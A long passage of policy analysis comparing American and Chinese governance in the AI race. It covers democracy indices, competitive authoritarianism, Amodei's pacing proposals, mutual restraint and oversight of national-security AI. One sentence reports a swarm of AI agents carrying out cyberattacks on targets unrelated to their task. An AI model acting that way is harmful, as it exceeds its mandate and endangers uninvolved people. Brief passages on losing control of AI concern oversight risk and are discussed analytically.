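The two countries differ most in how they punish companies and what the companies can do about it. Chinese firms may sue government agencies, and some win against local ones, but Alibaba accepted its fine without challenging it, and Ma largely disappeared from public life for several years. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won in one court and lost in another, and kept criticizing the government throughout. The United States has no equivalent of the travel limits, so an American engineer in a dispute with the government can still leave the country.

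The right to sue protects only companies willing to use it. Intel's directors, for example, accepted a deal without suing.

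## Does the division into democracies and autocracies still fit?

When researchers class countries as democracies or autocracies, one of the main things they score is the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the government. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, produces the largest set of such scores. According to its March 2026 edition, 2025 was the first year in more than fifty in which the United States was not a liberal democracy.

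### How V-Dem and Freedom House score countries

More than 4,200 scholars and country experts contribute to V-Dem's data. They rate narrow features of a country, such as whether its legislature would investigate illegal acts by the executive, and a statistical model combines their answers. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, rely mainly on the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. It has two ingredients. The electoral score, E, covers the quality of elections and the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful. The liberal score, C, covers civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. V-Dem's formula is:

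Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E^1.585 × C

The product of the elections score (E) and the checks score (C) has half the weight in the overall score, so a country needs both good elections and effective checks to score well. In 2025 the United States scored 0.74 on E, 0.75 on C and 0.57 overall.

Lührmann and colleagues sort countries into four classes using both the index and specific questions, including whether people have access to justice and whether officials enforce the law predictably. Britain therefore counts as an electoral democracy even though its score of 0.69 is higher than that of Italy, which counts as a liberal democracy with 0.64. V-Dem marks both as borderline. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but call the breakpoints between classes arbitrary.

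The American nonprofit Freedom House (2026) scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions, 10 about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100 points. The totals for the two categories, weighted equally, determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Analysts start from the previous year's score and usually change it only if something has happened to justify doing so.

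The table combines V-Dem's results with those in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

| Country | V-Dem score | V-Dem class | Freedom House total | Political rights (of 40) | Freedom House status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | Liberal democracy | 89 | 38 | Free |
| Britain | 0.69 | Electoral democracy | 92 | 39 | Free |
| Israel | 0.59 | Electoral democracy | 73 | 34 | Free |
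| United States | 0.57 | Electoral democracy | 81 | 32 | Free |
| India | 0.26 | Electoral autocracy | 62 | 31 | Partly Free |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | Closed autocracy | 18 | 5 | Not Free |
| China | 0.04 | Closed autocracy | 9 | −2 | Not Free |

China's political rights score is below zero because Freedom House subtracts points for forced demographic change.

Freedom House and V-Dem agree about China and the Emirates but not about India, the world's most populous country. India can count as a flawed democracy under Freedom House's scores, which put it only one point below the United States for political rights, but V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy.

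### Which side moved

V-Dem gave the United States 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The last drop was the largest in a single year in its American data, which begin in 1789. If China's score stayed at roughly 0.04, the gap between the two countries shrank from about 0.75 in 2023 to 0.53 in 2025. Even if China's score rose, it cannot have contributed much to the narrowing, because the scale starts at zero and China scores only 0.04. The United States still scored much closer to France than to China.

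Freedom House recorded a far smaller change in the same direction. The American score fell from 84 to 81, while China's stayed at 9. *Freedom in the World 2026* (Baker and Vaughan 2026) puts the American decline since 2005 at 12 points, so it began long before the AI race.

Part of the disagreement comes from the methods, since Freedom House adjusts last year's score and V-Dem's formula multiplies one weakness by another. V-Dem's experts also lowered their score for the legislature's power over the executive from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in more than a century, while their score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues point out that Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, nearly all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders and dismissed inspectors general at at least 17 agencies. Freedom of expression also fell sharply in a year when Trump personally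 sued two newspapers, and the White House and the Pentagon restricted reporters. Competition with China over AI explains little of these changes.

### Has the United States become competitive authoritarian?

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002 for systems that hold real elections but whose incumbents abuse state power to gain an unfair advantage. Opposition parties can campaign openly and sometimes win, but they may face hostile prosecutors, tax inspectors and broadcasters.

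In *The Path to American Authoritarianism*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs three weeks after Trump's second inauguration, Levitsky and Way argued that the United States was heading toward such a system. Without cancelling elections or rewriting the Constitution, Trump could put loyalists in charge of the Justice Department, the FBI and the tax agency and use those agencies against critics. Donors, editors and university presidents would then have good reason to stay out of politics, which would weaken the opposition without banning it. That May, writing with Daniel Ziblatt in The New York Times, they proposed judging a democracy by how much people risk by opposing its government. They thought that Americans, by that measure, no longer lived in a full democracy.

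Some events since then fit the argument closely. In April 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to investigate online fundraising platforms and named ActBlue, the main Democratic one. According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), a rival Republican platform did not face the same scrutiny. Several universities and media companies settled disputes on terms that suited the president. Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work also made criticizing the government riskier, although two courts disagreed about whether the company was excluded because of its speech.

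One reply is that much of the opposition has suffered these consequences and carried on. About seven million people joined protests against Trump on a single day in October 2025, and courts blocked many of the administration's orders. The political scientist Kurt Weyland compared populist governments in Europe and Latin America and found that they usually fail to destroy democracy unless institutions are already weak and an unusual crisis or windfall gives the leader overwhelming support. American institutions are old and hard to change, and Trump has never had that much support.

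Even V-Dem, which describes the United States in alarming terms, calls it a democracy. By Freedom House's scores, the country's elections work better than its Congress. It gets full marks on whether the opposition has a realistic chance of gaining power, but only 2 points out of 4 on whether elected representatives determine policy.

Levitsky and Way can answer that elections may stay competitive for years while intimidation spreads, and that nobody can count the donors who quietly stopped giving. But their test has no clear threshold. Every government imposes some burdens on its opponents, and in the early 1950s many Americans lost their jobs over suspected communist sympathies. Applied strictly, the test might mean that the United States was not a full democracy then either, even for white citizens whose right to vote was secure.

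### Could the experts be too pessimistic?

Most evidence of democratic backsliding depends on experts' judgment, which worrying news may influence. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) used measures that require less judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. Expert ratings may give a different picture because coders had become gloomier, or because leaders had switched to subtler methods that simple counts miss. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but thought the existing evidence did not justify claims of major global backsliding.

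Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tested the argument by predicting expert scores from easily observed facts. They found some backsliding, but it began later and was milder than in the published indices. Surveys of experts on American democracy have also tested for the suspected bias and found no sign of it.

The dispute is mostly about the world average, which fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025 even on V-Dem's figures. The scores of 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. Little and Meng's findings therefore do not show that the American decline is imaginary. Executive orders, dismissals and the days the House of Representatives spent out of session are easy to count. Deciding that such facts justify a fall of 0.18 rather than 0.05 takes judgment, so the direction of the American change is better established than its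 size.

### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they will take control in January 2027. An incumbent party's defeat is the kind of evidence Little and Meng prefer, because researchers can confirm it without relying on expert judgment.

Republicans lost their majorities even though officials had tried to influence the election, which makes the defeat more informative. At Trump's request, Republicans in Texas, Missouri and North Carolina redrew their congressional districts in 2025 to gain about seven seats. Democrats in California answered with a map meant to gain five. Trump also ordered states to demand proof of citizenship from voters, but a federal court blocked the order. The Justice Department sued 24 states that refused to hand over voter records.

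An American president can lose control of the legislature in an election, but Xi Jinping cannot. Members of lower congresses choose the delegates to China's national legislature, the Communist Party controls the nominations, and no opposition party may compete.

The midterms are less useful for deciding whether Levitsky and Way are right, because incumbents in competitive authoritarian systems sometimes lose. In 2018, Malaysian voters removed the coalition that had governed since independence in 1957. The American result does show that the playing field was not tilted enough to protect the ruling party.

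The midterms also left Trump in office with a veto, and much of his AI policy has relied on executive powers that need no new law. But V-Dem gave its lowest American marks to a Congress whose majority chose not to use its powers. The new majority can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to fund programs without amending the Constitution. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of recent episodes of democratic decline were eventually reversed, often around the first election after they began. V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years, so its next edition will be the first to reflect the midterms.

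### Other ways to classify states

The division into democracies and autocracies is still a good guide to whether citizens can remove their rulers, apart from disputed cases such as India, but it is less reliable for judging how a state uses AI on its own residents. V-Dem's index was not designed to measure this. Freedom House comes closer with its separate internet freedom ratings, which give up to 40 points for users' rights, including protection from surveillance. On that measure, China scored 0, the United Arab Emirates 5, India 17, Britain and France 24 each, and the United States 25.

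Those ratings separate China from the democracies about as clearly as the older indices do. But the United States scores as well as France, although V-Dem places it far behind France. The ratings cover June 2024 to May 2025, so they miss most of Trump's second term. They also exclude street cameras.

#### Authoritarian practices

The political scientist Marlies Glasius prefers to classify governments' practices rather than governments themselves. In *What authoritarianism is … and is not* (2018), she defines authoritarian practices as patterns of action that sabotage accountability to the people under someone's control, through secrecy, disinformation or the silencing of critics. Any type of government can engage in them. She distinguishes them from illiberal practices, which violate a person's autonomy or dignity.

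The distinction between acting illiberally and avoiding accountability is helpful with AI. An immigration officer who scans faces without good reason acts illiberally, even if everyone knows about it. An agency that secretly buys location data also avoids accountability. The study of six surveillance and military systems found features that enabled such conduct in both democracies and autocracies.

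Laws that require identity checks online are a harder case. Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) report in *Freedom on the Net 2025* that both free and autocratic countries are adopting them, sometimes with the legitimate aim of protecting children. A government that uses these checks to find and silence its critics is sabotaging accountability, whereas a parliament that debates the law in public and lets courts review it is not, though it may still be restricting anonymity too much.

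Glasius's approach cannot be used to determine whether voters can remove a government, and was not meant for that. It also has no natural scale, so a researcher who found authoritarian practices in both Denmark and North Korea would learn little about how the two countries differ without some way to weigh those practices.

#### Lawyers and engineers

In *Breakneck* (2025), Dan Wang calls the United States a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state". American leaders have often trained as lawyers, and their society is good at blocking things, both harmful and useful. Many of China's leaders trained as engineers. They built railways and power plants quickly, but also treated the population as something to engineer, as in the one-child policy and the COVID-19 lockdowns.

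Wang's contrast is little help in judging whether people can remove their rulers, because engineers can also run a democracy. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a graduate of France's leading engineering school, presided over a huge program of nuclear power plants and then lost the 1981 election.

The contrast between engineering and lawyerly societies fits AI better. China responded to an epidemic as an engineer would, with health codes. Americans have challenged police and immigration databases in court, sometimes successfully. But a lawyerly society can also watch its residents closely and justify all of it in writing, because government lawyers find legal ways to do what officials want. An agency may buy data, for example, precisely because no court has yet ruled that it needs a warrant.

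#### Control of computing power

A third approach sorts countries by their access to the chips that train and run AI. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu ask where the data centers are, which country's companies own them and which country's companies supply the chips. A government may be independent in only some of these respects. The Emirates, for example, will have an enormous AI campus on their own territory, but it will use American chips that the US government can refuse to sell.

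On this view, the United States and China belong together at the top, and most other countries depend on one or both. This grouping helps predict which countries can cut off which others. It doesn't help predict whether rulers can lose power, because it puts a country whose president has just lost Congress with one that has no competitive elections.

A country doesn't need many chips to watch its people. Facial recognition takes far less computing than training a frontier model, and governments with no AI industry can import complete systems from China or the United States. Who holds computing power within a country may matter more than how much the country has, because a private company that owns or rents its own can refuse to help with surveillance, as Anthropic did.

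## Does racing an autocracy sacrifice the values it is meant to defend?

The moral case for racing depends on the difference between regime types. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Critics reply that racing could destroy what it is meant to protect. Their argument has four steps:

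1. Racing requires a country to concentrate power, keep secrets and hurry.
2. Concentrated power, secrecy and haste damage democratic institutions.
3. The damage may outlast the race.
4. A democracy could therefore win the race and still lose what it was defending.

The conclusion is only that racing an autocracy could sacrifice the values the race is meant to defend. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still prefer a damaged democracy to a world dominated by China.

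### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a detailed version of the argument. The paper is about a government project to be the first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of the project assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power's deterrent. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from it.

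Racing raises the risk of war. If China believed that the United States was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack American data centers first. The United States could not easily avoid this through better security, because China would be more tempted to attack if it could no longer keep up by stealing the research.

Racing also makes people more likely to lose control of AI. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves very fast, because otherwise rivals catch up. But the faster AI improves, the less time people have to learn how to control it.

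The last danger is to democracy. Whoever controls an AI that can defeat foreign armies has the same advantage over everyone at home. Democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. Katzke and Futerman think such an AI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Choosing those principles requires public debate, which a secret and hurried project would prevent.

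This reasoning is convincing if AI gives one country a sudden and decisive advantage. If the benefits of AI spread gradually, as those of electricity did, no small group would gain that much power, but there would also be much less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead, which they do not oppose. Most American policy so far, including the chip controls, is closer to keeping a lead. Friedberg's account of the Cold War also shows that a democracy can compete for decades while rejecting the most centralizing proposals.

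### The effects of race rhetoric

A country might suffer some of these harms without being in a race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later titled a chapter on the subject "The most dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a similar argument that almost the only people promoting the stronger versions of the race story are in the West, and that many of them stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. According to the quoted passage, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

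If that is right, Americans could give up safeguards to beat a rival that is not trying to win the same contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the loosening of domestic rules a "deregulation sacrifice". Chinese drones and hacking tools could still be dangerous.

### Why Amodei thinks democracies must lead

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, shares Davidson and colleagues' worry that AI could free rulers from relying on people who might refuse orders. He fears that it would give autocrats four tools:

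- fully autonomous weapons, such as swarms of armed drones
- surveillance that could read all communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government
- propaganda from AI agents that get to know people over years and shape their opinions
- strategic advice, from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck"

A country with much better AI could use the same tools abroad. Amodei compares the resulting conflict to a war between humans and mice. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

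Amodei also answers objections, arguing that nuclear weapons might not deter an attacker whose AI could find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He thinks other countries' defenses against drones and hacking would work only with comparably powerful AI. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, a country that fell behind might never catch up. Even if several powers stayed level, each autocracy among them could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves. He therefore wants democracies to stop selling China chips and chipmaking tools, and to give their own armed forces and intelligence services advanced AI. Anthropic has made a similar case, arguing that democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

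Democracies come second on Amodei's list of threats. AI tools take few people to operate, so a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and spies on its citizens. He says a democracy may use AI to defend itself however it needs to, as long as this does not make it "more like our autocratic adversaries".

Under this rule, Amodei would prohibit outright using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He thinks existing American law might not prevent such surveillance, and would support new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

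He finds autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making harder to judge because democracies have legitimate uses for both. Drones, for example, have been essential to Ukraine's defense. His main fear is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He urges great caution and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee these systems. Anthropic was stricter in its dispute with the Pentagon and refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare at all.

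Amodei's rule only partly answers Katzke and Futerman, because it limits what a government does with AI, and they are also concerned with how a government develops AI and who controls it. A government could respect both prohibitions and still build its models in secret, where no court or legislature could examine the project. "More like our autocratic adversaries" is also vague, since any two armies that use drones are alike in that way. The rule is more useful if it means that a government should not use AI in ways that stop citizens from finding out what it does or voting it out of office.

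The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that Amodei's approach leaves out much of the world. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in any country, whether or not its government belongs to the coalition. This is a good reason to include China in safety agreements, but a weaker reason to sell it chips.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says two things changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each leading company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would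 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But the November essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

The plan leaves little room for democracies to slow down alone. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks they can slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Dan Wang put that lead at six to nine months, while Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei therefore needs a bigger lead, Chinese cooperation or both. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting tighter restrictions to widen the American lead significantly over three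 to five years.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. Parrack thinks America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, so it could recover lost time quickly. This advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed.

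Critics attacked the September essay from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump. Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to the Associated Press article *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war.

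In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considers Amodei sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares evaluators embedded in AI companies to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's employees earn may also end up applying for jobs there. Karpf is right about voluntary evaluation but goes too far in concluding that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already called in June for binding rules like those for aircraft, and in his September essay he asks governments to require evaluators at other companies.

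Bauschard accepts that the United States must keep up with China but asks what a "lead in AI" means, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots and drone factories. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he writes that Chinese projects would also risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control. It is harder to say what counts as a lead, and this matters a great deal if the size of the lead determines how far companies may slow down.

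### A worked comparison of harms

Invented numbers help show where Amodei and his critics disagree. Suppose racing cuts the chance of an autocracy dominating the world from 20 to 12 percent, but adds a 10 percent chance of serious democratic decline at home. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is a mistake, because it adds 10 points of risk and removes only 8.

Now suppose citizens can reverse half of such declines with little lasting harm. The expected harm from racing falls to 5 points, and racing becomes worthwhile. The table adds two cases, with harm measured in the same units.

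| Assumptions | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcomes are equally bad and no decline is reversible | 8 | 10 | Not racing |
| The outcomes are equally bad and half of declines are reversible | 8 | 5 | Racing |
| As above, but racing adds a 4 percent chance of an equally bad war or loss of control | 8 | 9 | Not racing |
| Foreign dominance is twice as bad and no decline is reversible | 16 | 10 | Racing |

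If the outcomes are equally bad and racing adds no risk of war, racing is the better choice once more than a fifth of democratic declines are reversible. Nord and colleagues found that about 70 percent of recent declines were eventually reversed, which seems to favor racing. But those countries may not have recovered fully, and their rulers still needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI removed that need, as Amodei and others fear, far fewer declines might be reversible.

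The chance of autocratic dominance is also unknown, as is how much racing would reduce it, because there is no record of past AI races from which to estimate either. Racing could even increase that chance if it pushed China to try harder or gave Chinese spies better research to steal. How bad each outcome would be is partly a moral judgment, on which people in Taiwan and Ohio might reasonably differ.

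### Do limits survive when a rival has none?

Amodei's position requires a democracy to keep its limits while competing with a government that does not share them. Democracies have a mixed record of doing this. The United States entered the First World War largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. In December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American navy ordered its own submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning.

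Biological weapons are a more encouraging example. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The United States did not restart its program even after learning of the violation. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by going without biological ones, whereas giving up submarine attacks on Japanese shipping would have meant losing a major military advantage.

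By this standard, Amodei's two firm limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and mass propaganda aimed at them, are sensible. Neither practice would do much to help the United States defeat China, so Chinese use of them puts little pressure on the United States to abandon a ban. The pressure to allow autonomous weapons is much greater. If Chinese drones could react faster because no human had to approve each shot, American commanders would want the same.

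The firm prohibitions face more pressure from within the country. The recent growth in American surveillance owes more to immigration enforcement than to China, and a president who wanted to monitor opponents would not need a foreign rival to do so. Officials could still use one as an excuse, for instance by describing mass surveillance as a search for Chinese agents. The bans therefore need legal protection whether or not China shows restraint.

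### Does autocracy at home mean aggression abroad?

A country's form of government may be a poor guide to how it treats other countries. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Chinese Communist Party. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. But China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force.

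The type of autocracy also seems to matter. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that personalist dictators and military juntas started more international conflicts than democracies did, while civilian autocracies in which other leaders could hold the ruler to account were about as peaceful as democracies. China used to fit this accountable civilian type fairly well, but it fits less well as Xi Jinping has concentrated power.

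Amodei's argument does not depend on China being unusually aggressive now, because a country that gained overwhelming power could change its aims later. But Chinese leaders can reason the same way about the United States. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei had earlier called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to become a war. The race could therefore cause some Chinese aggression.

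China's repression of its own people is also a weak reason to race. The Chinese police already have facial recognition, and an American lead would not take it away. Chip controls might limit how powerful the surveillance becomes, but that is a much smaller benefit than preventing China from dominating other countries.

### Could rivals agree to hold back?

The worked comparison considers only racing and not racing, but a third option is for both sides to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. People often call mutual restraint hopeless because they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

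In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then earns 10*p* points on average, and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, about 11 percent, so it doesn't require much trust in the rival.

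The result depends on the score of 2 for a country that races alone. A government that believed it could control superintelligence and use it to dominate the world might score that outcome at 12, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman give the lone racer a low score because of the dangers of war, lost control and upheaval at home, so agreement is much easier if leaders in both countries believe in those dangers. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

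Trust also depends on inspection. The Soviet biological weapons program shows how easily a government can cheat on a treaty that lacks inspections. But inspectors who learn enough to detect cheating may also learn military secrets, so governments often prefer an arms race to a treaty. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than most weapons, since training it would probably need enormous data centers that satellites can see. This advantage would shrink if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites. Companies also train their most capable models for ordinary customers, so an inspector might struggle to tell a forbidden project from a commercial one.

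China has accepted intrusive inspection before. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese civil nuclear sites alongside Chinese regulators who work under party-led ministries. Chinese regulators are not independent of the party, but they can still be competent and let outsiders check their work.

American officials have become somewhat more open to talks. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By October he also thought more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). The White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow either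 country down, so IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress similarly urged them to discuss slowing down.

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering" and calling for all parties to work together. A Chinese technology commentator told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by seeking both cooperation with China and restrictions on it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union, yet Washington and Moscow still negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. Restrictions may make China less willing to talk, but they don't rule out an agreement.

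An agreement would carry its own risks for democracy, because the government would have to monitor chips and research at private companies, and officials could abuse that power. But foreign inspectors would make it harder to run a secret project, one of the things Katzke and Futerman fear most. In the worked comparison, racing came out 3 points ahead when half of declines were reversible. An agreement that cut the chance of autocratic dominance from 20 to 15 percent would do better than racing if it caused less than 2 points of harm at home.

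## What keeps national-security AI accountable in a democracy?

Amodei's proposed bans on domestic surveillance and propaganda would work only if someone outside the security agencies could find out whether officials were obeying them. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes two obstacles to this. Secrecy rules hide much of what soldiers and intelligence officers do, and the AI models they use may reach results that their operators cannot explain. An overseer with clearance to see the secret work may therefore still be unable to learn how a model reached its results.

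Oversight of a civilian program often starts with someone it has harmed. Anyone Amsterdam's welfare software wrongly flagged could complain, and the city published the test results. If an intelligence agency's model ranked a million travelers by risk and analysts investigated the top thousand, the travelers would never learn that the list existed, so none of them would sue or call a reporter. A senator with the right clearance could ask why someone ranked 40th, but the analysts might not know.

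In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) thinks Deeks is especially good on how the double black box hampers insiders. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that an AI system contributed to civilian deaths or helped write an intelligence report, so they cannot tell which incidents to investigate. Rivalry with China can also weaken oversight without any change in the law, because both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war, so members may not be keen to find out about such incidents.

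Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI. It would keep AI out of nuclear command and control, create a joint committee on AI, and make officials report certain uses. Deeks models this reporting on existing laws that require presidents to tell Congress about covert actions and to notify it within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. Deeks also proposes an expert board with access to secrets, and wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions.

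Patel welcomes more reporting but points out that a covert action is a single event, while an AI system on a battlefield may run continuously. Few legislators have staff who could assess everything it produces. Congress could avoid part of this problem by requiring notice when an agency adopts a system, changes its purpose or discovers a serious error.

### The Church Committee

The United States has repaired its oversight of secret agencies before. In December 1974, The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists at home. A Senate investigation led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, then found that presidents of both parties had used the agencies against Americans. The CIA had opened and photographed more than 200,000 letters, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had collected copies of millions of telegrams. The FBI had tried to break up civil rights groups and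 sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

Congress then created permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires the government to convince a special court that a target is a foreign power or its agent before wiretapping inside the country to gather intelligence.

Congress imposed these limits in the middle of the Cold War, so a democracy can restrain its spies while competing with a dangerous autocracy. But the political conditions were unusually favorable, because Watergate had just discredited presidential secrecy and the opposition party controlled Congress. The limits also came only after the telegram program had run for thirty years, and they did not fully last. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration secretly started a surveillance program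 called Stellarwind outside the 1978 law, and Congress wrote parts of the program into law in 2008.

### Congress and the inspectors general

Congress's intelligence committees can see a lot if they know what to ask for. Congress can also ban a practice or refuse to fund it, but a president can veto the bill. The committees have mostly investigated after the fact. The Senate committee began its full study of CIA torture in 2009, after Barack Obama had ended the program. During the study, CIA officers searched computers reserved for the committee's staff. The committee published a summary in December 2014.

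The CIA's inspector general confirmed that search. Inspectors general work inside agencies, have a legal right to most records and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can uncover problems that judges miss. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications the surveillance court had approved to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

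An inspector general can only recommend changes, and the defense secretary can halt some inquiries on national security grounds as long as the secretary informs Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did at many agencies in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued.

Other internal overseers are weaker still. Patel notes that privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need. The agencies' chief AI officers must both promote AI and make sure it is safe and respects rights, which gives them a reason to overlook problems.

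### The surveillance court and Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can stop surveillance before it starts. Its members are federal judges with life tenure, but they usually hear only the government's side. Under Section 702, the main part of the 2008 law, agencies could target foreigners abroad without an individual court order and collect their communications with Americans. The judges instead reviewed the general rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collected, once a year. The program had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024.

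FBI agents could search this material for Americans without a warrant. The bureau has admitted improperly searching for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests and people involved in the January 6 Capitol riot, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In 2022 the court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread" but let the program continue. Pressure from judges and Congress helped reduce the FBI's searches for Americans from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, though the number rose to 7,413 in 2025.

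AI may make such counts less useful. A model that continuously sorted the whole database could expose far more about Americans than thousands of typed searches, yet might count as one search or none. Patel suggests that the court could use its yearly review to regulate AI in the program, and that Congress could require the government to consider declassifying the resulting opinions.

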